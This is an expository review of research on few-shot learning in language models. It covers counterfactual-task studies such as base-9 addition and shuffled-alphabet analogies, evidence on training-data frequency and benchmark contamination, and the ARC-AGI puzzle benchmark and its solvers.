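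He proposed to settle it by comparing GPT-3's scores on real arithmetic with its scores on invented ones. If GPT-3 had the general skill, he expected three things:

- Its scores on invented arithmetics would be roughly as good as on real arithmetic, or a bit worse.
- They would at least be far above guessing.
- They would depend more on how simple the invented system was than on how closely it resembled real arithmetic.

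The last prediction is the most useful. Under one possible rule, the answer to "3 @ 7" is whichever number is larger. This rule is very simple but almost never agrees with addition. A second rule is ordinary addition, except that sums in the forties come out three too low and sums in the seventies five too high. It usually agrees with addition but takes longer to describe. A model with the general skill should find the first rule easier, while a model that knows only real arithmetic should score better on the second, where ordinary addition is usually right.

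dxu objected that many people would fail such a test. Working out an unfamiliar operation from a few examples is the kind of question that IQ tests ask, and we don't usually conclude that those who get it wrong have no general reasoning ability. This is a fair point about failures, and it means the test needs a human comparison. It does not affect what a success would show.

### Adding in base 9

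Three years later, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) came closest to nostalgebraist's test. It changed the rules of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and guitar chords, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2 on them.

They described a task as a function f that depends on a set of background conditions w, which they called a world. For addition, w includes the number base. Counting in base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is 10. Adding 27 and 62 then goes as follows:

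1. In the units column, 7 + 2 is nine, which base 9 writes as 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, which gives another 10.
3. The answer is 100, where ordinary addition gives 89.

Addition in another base follows the same steps as in base 10, except that columns carry at a different value. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned addition in general should do about equally well in both bases, while a model whose method is tied to base 10 should do worse in the other base.

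A model might also fail because it missed or misunderstood the instruction about the base. They therefore added what they called a counterfactual comprehension check, an easier question that has different answers in the two worlds. For addition, they asked for the next whole number, which after 18 is 20 in base 9. GPT-4's scores, on 1,000 sums and 200 check questions per base, were:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
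|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| The same, with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of the check questions on where base 9 overflows but got most of the sums wrong, so a misunderstood instruction is unlikely to explain the errors. If it had handled each of the two columns as reliably as the check questions, it would have got about 81% of the sums right (0.9 × 0.9).

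The other models did far worse. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 9.8% in base 9, and Claude and PaLM-2 scored below 1%. The last two results are harder to interpret because those models also failed about half of the check questions. For randomly chosen two-digit numbers, about a quarter of base-9 sums look the same as in base 10, because no column overflows. A model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would get those right by accident. Since Claude scored only 0.2% without the step-by-step prompt, the test must have consisted almost entirely of sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so GPT-4's 23.4% did not come from ordinary base-10 addition.

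GPT-4's results therefore matched only one of nostalgebraist's three predictions. Its score was far above guessing, but also far below its base-10 score. The third prediction failed too, because GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9. The rules for the two bases are equally simple, and base 9 is closer to base 10, so neither simplicity nor resemblance to real arithmetic explains the difference. Wu and colleagues pointed out that bases 8 and 16 are more common than 9 and 11, so GPT-4's training data probably included more examples of them.

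Wu and colleagues' experiments do not exactly match nostalgebraist's proposal, because they stated the rule in the prompt, while he wanted the model to infer it from examples. Their main experiment gave no examples, so it did not measure few-shot ability.

### What sixteen examples did

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on few-shot ability. Wu and colleagues put up to 16 solved sums, with the working written out, in front of GPT-4's question:

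| K | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, the first example raised GPT-4's score by 37 points, and the other fifteen together added less than 3. We would expect this early jump if GPT-4 could already add in base 8 and the first example only cued that ability. In base 9, the first example added less than 10 points and the later ones together added 40, a slower rise that theory associates with learning from the examples. Few results in this literature show both patterns in the same model on such similar tasks.

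Wu and colleagues were more pessimistic. They noted that the gains were levelling off and thought that more examples were unlikely to close the gap with base 10. That is reasonable for base 9, where doubling K from 8 to 16 added 2.6 points, but less convincing for base 11, where it added 7.3. They also gave less weight to how much the examples had already narrowed the gap. In base 9, the examples cut it by about four fifths, from 59.6 points to 11.5.

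It is less clear what GPT-4 learned. The prompt already named the base, so the examples did not have to convey the rule. They may have helped GPT-4 make fewer mistakes by showing it how to write out the carrying, in which case it learned a procedure but did not discover a rule. A cleaner test would leave out the name of the base, so that the model had to infer it from the sums. The dip after one example in bases 11 and 16 is a further complication, which Wu and colleagues suspected had to do with the letters these bases use as extra digits.

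### How to read a drop

GPT-4 did worse under changed rules on nearly every task. These are some of its scores with the step-by-step prompt:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
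| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | Verb comes first | 76.0 | 69.0 | 95.0 |
| Place the fingers for a guitar chord | Lowest string tuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100.0 |

The most striking result is from the compass task, where GPT-4 answered every check question about the new directions correctly but placed all three objects correctly only 9% of the time.

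A drop like this is good evidence that the usual score depends partly on something that does not carry over to the new rule. A tester who saw only the 98% score would overestimate how well GPT-4 reasons about directions in general. Wu and colleagues attributed the drops to overfitting, meaning the models had adapted too closely to the usual version of each task.

But the model may have a real procedure that is reliable only where it has had a lot of practice, so a drop does not show that it was reciting stored answers. In base 9, GPT-4 scored 38.6% on two-digit sums and 14.6% on four-digit sums, about what we would expect from a procedure that gets each column right 62% of the time (0.62² is 0.38 and 0.62⁴ is 0.15). The fit is loose, because GPT-4 did better than this on three-digit sums. Wu and colleagues took the much slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, but the accuracy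 of a well-practiced procedure that rarely goes wrong would also decline slowly as sums get longer.

The new version of a task may also simply be harder. "Reasoning or Reciting?" acknowledges that base 11 has an extra digit, and that musicians often find a note in an unusual key by recalling it in the usual one and then shifting it, which adds a step. The paper did not test people on these tasks. It expects that they might also do worse in limited time, but could get the answers right with long enough to think and revise. That is plausible for base 9, but there are no measurements to answer dxu's objection.

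A small drop doesn't prove that a model reasons in general terms either, because the changed rule may also be familiar. PaLM-2 placed objects more accurately with north and south swapped (95%) than with the normal compass (84%). Wu and colleagues suggested that its training data included graphics software in which the vertical axis points down. They also worried that if a logic puzzle about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model could change the word back and solve the version it memorized.

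"Reasoning or Reciting?" treats reasoning and reciting as compatible. Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones, and harder versions of a task lowered both scores. Some of the skill evidently carries over. The ordinary score can rank models fairly well while exaggerating what each can do.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Another dispute concerns tasks in which the model does have to infer the rule. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved a range of analogy problems about as well as people did. Some of the problems used strings of letters. In such a problem, "a b c d" might become "a b c f", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is "i j k n".

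They called this zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved analogies. But the first pair of strings is in effect one solved example of a rule the prompt never states, so these problems are closer to nostalgebraist's proposal than the base-9 sums are.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be repeating patterns from its training data. They argued that if GPT-3 could reason by analogy, the choice of alphabet should not matter. To test this, they replaced the alphabet with a shuffled one ("x y l k w b f z t n j r q a ...") and increased the steps between letters from one place to two. They also tested people, mainly to confirm that the problems were solvable.

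In this alphabet, the same rule turns "q a h v" into "q a h m", because m comes two places after v. It turns "k w b f" into "k w b t", because the next two letters after f are z and t. Someone who reverted to the normal alphabet would answer "k w b h".

GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these problems than on ordinary ones. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found much the same in a separate study in early 2024. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they added comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues, in which the models had to give the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. The GPT models were generally accurate on these checks, so they mostly understood what the new order meant.

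### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to both critiques. They pointed out that their original tests had included number puzzles they had invented, which GPT-3 could not have seen, and that it had done better than people on them. They also argued that poor counting could explain the failures. In a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models are bad at counting, so GPT-4 might identify the analogy and still get the position wrong.

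To test this, they gave GPT-4 the same kind of problems, 600 without the ability to write and run code and 120 with it. They also had 196 people solve six problems each. People did significantly better than GPT-4 alone. With code, GPT-4's accuracy was not significantly different from theirs. Nobody had told it to use code or suggested that letter positions mattered. On the "k w b f" problem, it looked up the position of each letter, found that the last one had moved from 15 to 17 (counting from zero), and applied the same step to f.

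Judging from the error counts that Webb and colleagues published, GPT-4 with code solved 67% of the one-step problems and 50% of the two-step problems. Its results on ten problems that required extending a sequence with a two-step jump support their explanation particularly well. GPT-4 got nine wrong, all without using code to measure the jump, and got the tenth right after using code to measure it.

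However, the two conditions differed in more than the code. The prompt for GPT-4 alone asked for the answer and no explanation, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length before answering, so part of the improvement could come from the extra reasoning. The researchers also repeated the question whenever GPT-4 with code declined to answer. In addition, 120 problems are too few to rule out a modest difference from people. The comprehension checks of Lewis and Mitchell are a further difficulty. A model that can name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet has most of what it needs for a one-step problem, although it must still work out from the example that the problem calls for a step.

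Webb and colleagues dealt more thoroughly with the possibility that GPT-4 had seen the problems in training. They made up a second shuffled alphabet, because Hodel and West had published their problems before this version of GPT-4 was trained. GPT-4 with code did about as well on the new alphabet as on the first. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, trained before the problems were published, did about as badly as the newer one.

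They also examined the wrong answers. In one problem, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", and the solver has to do the same to "h r q a j". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, which gives "j r q a h". But swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example equally well and gives "h a q r j". Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39%, among people's errors. If we count those answers as correct, GPT-4's accuracy with code rises from 58% to about 78%. A single example often does not determine the rule, so the score depends partly on whether the solver prefers the same rule as the person who wrote the test.

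The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the test should measure. Webb and colleagues compare counting to the incidental demands that psychologists try to remove when they test young children or animals. They concede that people don't need to write a program to solve these puzzles. The runs with code are the fairer test of whether GPT-4 could infer a rule from one example, and they suggest that it often could. If the test is meant to measure whether the model can do this unaided, as people do, GPT-4 in 2024 could, but much less reliably.

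### A language from one book

Learning a language from scratch demands much more than adapting to base 9 or a shuffled alphabet, which are small changes to familiar systems. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received several hundred pages of reference material by a field linguist, including a grammar, and had to translate between Kalamang and English in both directions.

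The chrF metric scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short runs of letters with those in a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models could have known hardly any Kalamang beforehand, so their translations must have drawn heavily on the prompt.

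A grammar book contains both explanations of the rules and sample sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences and very little from the explanations. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

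This result is mixed evidence of few-shot ability. The translated sentences are solved examples, and they helped the models in a language where there was almost nothing to recognize. But sentence pairs also supply vocabulary, and a model can improve much by finding a similar sentence and reusing its words, without learning any grammar. The models' difficulty in using stated rules is similar to GPT-4's results on base-9 sums, where naming the rule helped less than demonstrating it.

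### Models that reason before they answer

All these results come from models released between 2020 and 2024, and much of those models' difficulty was in following steps accurately. Reasoning models should have much less trouble with carrying in base 9 or finding a letter's place in a list, especially if they can run code.

The first tests of such models only partly fit this expectation. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on common tasks and rare variants of them, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 improved most over earlier models on the rare variants. But it still tended to do better on common tasks and likely answers, and it needed less reasoning to get them right.

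*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reported less favorable results. It changed a phrase in each of its elementary school problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. The scores of leading models, including o1 and DeepSeek's R1, fell by as much as 60%. Wu and colleagues had stated the new rule openly, but these prompts did not mention the change. A model could therefore fail by assuming that the question contained a mistake and answering the usual version.

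Neither study repeated the base-9 sums, and both tested models that are now well behind the best. Most of the 2023 gap has probably closed for rules that are stated clearly in the prompt and that the model can apply step by step. There is less reason to assume this for changes that the model has to detect on its own.

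## Evidence from what was in the training data

When a model does worse under a changed rule, it probably relied on something from its training, but the experiment does not show what. Wu and colleagues could only suspect that GPT-4 added better in base 8 than in base 9 because it had seen base 8 more often. Researchers with access to the training text can search it and compare what the model gets right with what the text contains. This evidence is observational because nobody randomly chose which questions went into the text, so a match between the text and the model's correct answers can have several explanations.

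### GPT-3's search for its own test questions

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 17. They looked for just two forms of each problem, one with a plus sign and an equals sign and one with the word "plus". For subtraction, they found 2 problems out of 2,000. Given fifty examples, GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the addition problems correctly. If it had memorized all those answers, the search must have missed more than 90 problems for every one it found.

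The search could have missed many versions of the test problems. For 348 + 276, it would not have found 276 + 348, the two numbers set out in a column, or a sentence about 348 sheep and 276 goats. Memorization on that scale still seems unlikely, because GPT-3 made carrying errors. But the search does not show how many other sums were in the training data, which matters more for whether GPT-3 learned to add from its prompt.

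Brown and colleagues also looked for benchmark questions in GPT-3's training text. They had tried to remove these before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and rescored GPT-3 on the rest. On a quarter of the benchmarks, they flagged more than half the questions, yet most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier.

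The search was least informative about symbol insertion, one of GPT-3's best results for learning from examples. The software ignored punctuation, so it treated a word with stray symbols between its letters the same as the plain word.

### Accuracy on common and rare numbers

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, therefore studied GPT-J, which learned from a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then gave GPT-J 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Their measure was

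performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in per cent, with the gap for the first number in percentage points. In the last two columns, the prompt used "#" instead of "plus", so GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples.

| K | Multiplication | Gap | Addition | Gap | Addition with "#" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
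| 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J solved at least 77.6% of the multiplications with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% of those with the rarest. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on both sets. They also criticized Brown and colleagues' search for exact problems in the training data, since counts of single numbers were enough to predict accuracy.

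In the table, two examples raised accuracy on ordinary addition from 1.6% to 88.2%, and fourteen more did not raise it further, as we would expect if GPT-J only needed to recognize the task or the answer format. When "#" stood for addition, accuracy rose slowly with more examples and reached only 26.2%. GPT-J could evidently add, and a single sum such as 23 # 18 = 41 would suggest addition to most people, so GPT-J was slow to use the evidence in its prompt.

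Razeghi and colleagues took the widening gap in the last column as a further sign that examples steer a model towards patterns in its training text. This evidence is less convincing because accuracy more than tripled between two and sixteen examples while the gap only about doubled, so the advantage of common numbers shrank relative to accuracy.

### Is frequency the cause?

Common numbers also tend to be easier to work with. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small integers and round numbers dominate training text, and people find it easier to multiply by 2 or 10 than by 87. The most frequent tenth of the first numbers in GPT-J's test problems contains only about ten numbers, probably including several small or round ones. Razeghi and colleagues said they were not making a causal claim and might have missed other explanations.

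Comparing numbers of similar size makes the difficulty more nearly equal. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. The difficulty is still not quite equal, because multiples of 24 can end in only five different digits, while multiples of 23 can end in any digit.

The effect also depended on the task. With sixteen examples, GPT-J made no errors converting decades to years, so there was no gap. When it converted years to months, it scored 56.7%, with a gap of 58.7 points. Converting decades to years means adding a zero, whatever the number, so a model that has picked up this rule does not need to have seen the particular number often.

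*Tokenization counts* (2024) found little or no effect of frequency on the arithmetic errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the study did not have the models' training text, so it had to estimate frequency from the order in which OpenAI's software had merged characters into tokens. A cleaner test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers appear. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that frequency has some effect, but a smaller one than a gap of more than 70 points suggests.

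### Test questions and test tasks

Contamination means that the training text contains the test's own questions or close variants of them. A developer can also prepare a model for the type of task without using any test questions, by adding other multiple-choice questions to the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), and they do not regard it as cheating. It can be indirect, as when developers choose training text by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does it openly, with a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

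To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They fitted the scores to

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in training, c is the point on the log scale below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

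Their correction was to give every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead, in percentage points, almost disappeared:

| Benchmark | Lead before | Lead after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | 93% |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | 97% |

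Newer models were mostly better at answering by letter, and memorized questions do not seem to explain their lead on MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the full text of each MMLU answer instead of its letter, the lead fell to 0.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, newer models had no real lead with full-text answers but were 12 points ahead with lettered ones.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model some mathematics. Older models scored as well as newer ones after this training, so it can supply whatever the older models lacked, which may have included real mathematical skill.

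Both tests used prompts with five solved examples. A tester who saw only the original scores might have thought that the newer models learned more from those examples, when the difference came from their earlier training. Sudden jumps with scale, which dxu had cited in GPT-3's defence, can be misread in the same way. After older models had trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, their MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about a twenty-third of the computation otherwise needed.

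A weakness of this correction is that its result depends on the training data chosen. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on different sets of 1,000 problems and found that its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. They proposed training each model on a single solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding answers that match the model's own most common answer. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics had a reported average lead of 27 points over their shared base model, but this lead nearly vanished once all of them, including the base model, had the new training. Models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions kept an advantage, so familiarity with the task does not explain every gain.

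### Near copies

The line between test questions and test tasks is not sharp. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test question but contain enough information for a model to solve it. They searched 1% of the initial training text and all of the later training sets of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. GPT-3's 13-word filter would have removed only 0.10% of the MBPP duplicate pairs and 6.09% of the CodeForces ones.

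Using exact matching, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions overlap heavily with DCLM-baseline, a public training dataset.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 85.8% on that half, and to 86.2% on the half with no duplicates. Accuracy stayed flat on a related set of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was confined to MuSR. Duplicates barely helped on a set of logic puzzles, while duplicates of MBPP, a programming test, also improved scores on another programming test.

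The MuSR result shows a problem with the check on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues compared scores on flagged and unflagged questions, which works only if training on a copied question helps the model answer that question and no others. If it helps equally with the rest of the benchmark, the two scores will match even though both are too high.

### Public questions and fresh equivalents

Instead of searching the training text, testers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8K. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorized answers.

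The most informative recent comparison is by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*. They had a language model turn each public problem into a question template, a generator of new values and a program that computes the answer. The program had to reproduce the original answer before they used it to make new problems. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set that is at least as difficult. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

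| Benchmark | Public problems | Fresh problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME sets. Scores on Beyond-AIME hardly changed, so rewriting hard problems did not in general make them harder. Scores fell more on the older competition, which is also consistent with models having seen more of its problems. Models sometimes carried over part of the old solution, such as a square grid, to a problem where it no longer applied.

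But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the drops amount to about four problems for 2024 and two for 2025. Cheng and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the differences between models, which doesn't account for the chance that the new numbers made a few of the 2024 problems harder. They got similar results when two other language models wrote the new versions, so the drops are less likely to be an accident of one rewriting. The models still averaged 70% on the new versions of the 2024 problems, so familiarity explains only part of their success.

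Familiarity may also change rankings. One model fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on the fresh 2024 problems. By contrast, Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that rewording the questions hardly affected the ranking of 47 older models on four benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings. They used 3,691 questions, so luck had less influence. But rewording usually leaves the answer unchanged, and a model may still recognize it. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. Rewording can also make questions harder for every model, and on one benchmark even uncontaminated models lost about 21 points.

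These comparisons provide little direct evidence about few-shot ability. Cheng and colleagues used no solved examples, and Zhang and colleagues used five in their main tests. To tell whether familiarity explains a few-shot gain, a tester would need scores with and without examples on both the old and the new questions.

### Models with unpublished training data

Most leading models are closed, so outsiders cannot count how often numbers appear in their training text or search it for near copies of test questions. They also cannot apply Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' correction unless the company lets them train the model further. Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release is a poor substitute. Xiao and Cheng found that the few models too old to have trained on the benchmark were also much weaker, so a difference in scores could come from either exposure or ability.

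Testers can try fresh questions on any model they can query, but they can infer familiarity with the old questions only from the model's answers. A model's written reasoning can also contain clues, such as apparent traces of ARC-AGI material, but confirming contamination requires the training data. Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger test: rewriting both an old set of problems and one published after every model finished training. If familiarity explains a drop in scores after rewriting, the drop should appear only on the old set.

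To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their unpublished problems through the companies' services, so they held a few back in case the rest ended up in training data.

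## Grid puzzles built to require learning from a few examples

Rewritten and unpublished questions make memorized answers less useful, but they still test familiar skills such as school arithmetic. In 2019, François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a test in which every question has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few solved examples. His puzzles have become the best-known test of this ability in AI systems.

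### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can bring a system to any level of skill by building in enough knowledge of the task or giving it enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

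He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition takes account of the range of tasks, the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it has had) and the generalization difficulty, which is how far the test departs from that practice. For a given level of skill, the idea is roughly

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

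Two solvers can get the same score even if one needed only three examples and the other also needed three million practice problems. A tester can't tell which one learned more efficiently without knowing how they prepared.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only this kind of efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is a manifestation of it. This weaker claim is enough to justify a test of few-shot learning.

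### How a puzzle works

Chollet published his puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually has about three demonstrations, and each demonstration is a pair of colored grids, one before a change and one after it. The solver gets a new "before" grid and has two attempts to produce the exact "after" grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colors.

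Here is a very small puzzle of this kind. The grids are one row high, and digits stand for colors, as in the text version that language models usually receive.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 6 6 2 6 6 | 2 |
| Second demonstration | 1 4 9 | 4 |
| Third demonstration | 8 3 5 3 8 | 5 |
| Test | 7 2 5 | ? |

After the first demonstration, the rule could be to give the rarest color, the smallest number or the middle color. In the second, no color is rarer than the others and the smallest number is 1, so only the middle color still fits. The third demonstration also fits that rule, so the answer is 2.

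Real puzzles use larger grids and harder rules, such as removing the highest and lowest objects in a picture. They require no language or factual knowledge. Chollet assumed only what he called core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, arithmetic with small numbers and basic geometry, which children have by about age four.

These puzzles are designed so that only the examples show what to do. GPT-3 could do most two-digit sums without examples because "plus" specified the task, but "7 2 5" on its own doesn't specify one. A solver that doesn't see the examples should score close to zero, so nearly the whole score is a gain from them. Guessing hardly helps, since there are a billion ways to color a three-by-three grid with ten colors.

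The design doesn't determine how a solver gets from the demonstrations to the rule. The solver might construct a rule it has never used, or it might pick one from a large stock it has already practiced, which would be task recognition.

### How solvers improved

For several years, the best solvers searched through combinations of grid operations. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes their progress as gradual. In 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a hidden set of puzzles. The best entry, from the ARChitects team, solved 53.5%.

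The ARChitects fine-tuned a language model on puzzles and then used test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights again for each puzzle in the test. One way to do this is to hide the output of one demonstration, put the others in the prompt and train the model to produce the hidden output. Three demonstrations give three such exercises. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 total, and swapping colors gives many more. The ARChitects also checked whether the model still assigned an answer a high probability after they rotated or mirrored the puzzle.

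A good score from test-time training can be evidence of few-shot ability, because the solver gets only a few examples of the rule. It is not evidence of in-context learning, since test-time training changes the model's weights.

Reasoning models took a different route. Late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 76% on a hidden set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a low setting for reasoning effort and 88% at a high one. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2, with the same format but more complex puzzles, early the next year. According to ARC Prize (2025), these were some of the leading scores on it at the end of 2025:

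| Solver | Score in per cent | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.03 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software from the company Poetiq | 54 | $31 |

Poetiq added a refinement loop. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the language model writes a program for the puzzle, and the software repeatedly runs it, checks the result and has errors fixed. The program can be checked against the demonstrations because their correct outputs are known. However, it can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the test grid.

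*Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 several refinement systems had reached 85% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2 at roughly $4 to $9 per puzzle, but cautions that the underlying models may have seen the public puzzles in training.

That explanation applies less well to the competition, where solvers run offline on unpublished puzzles. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, had written in January that high accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. Their forecast about accuracy held up well, but the one about efficiency is harder to assess, because the contest limits computing during the test but not how much a solver is trained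 beforehand.

### Small networks trained from scratch

A few solvers start with almost no prior training. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights. It sets them at random before each puzzle and trains them on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

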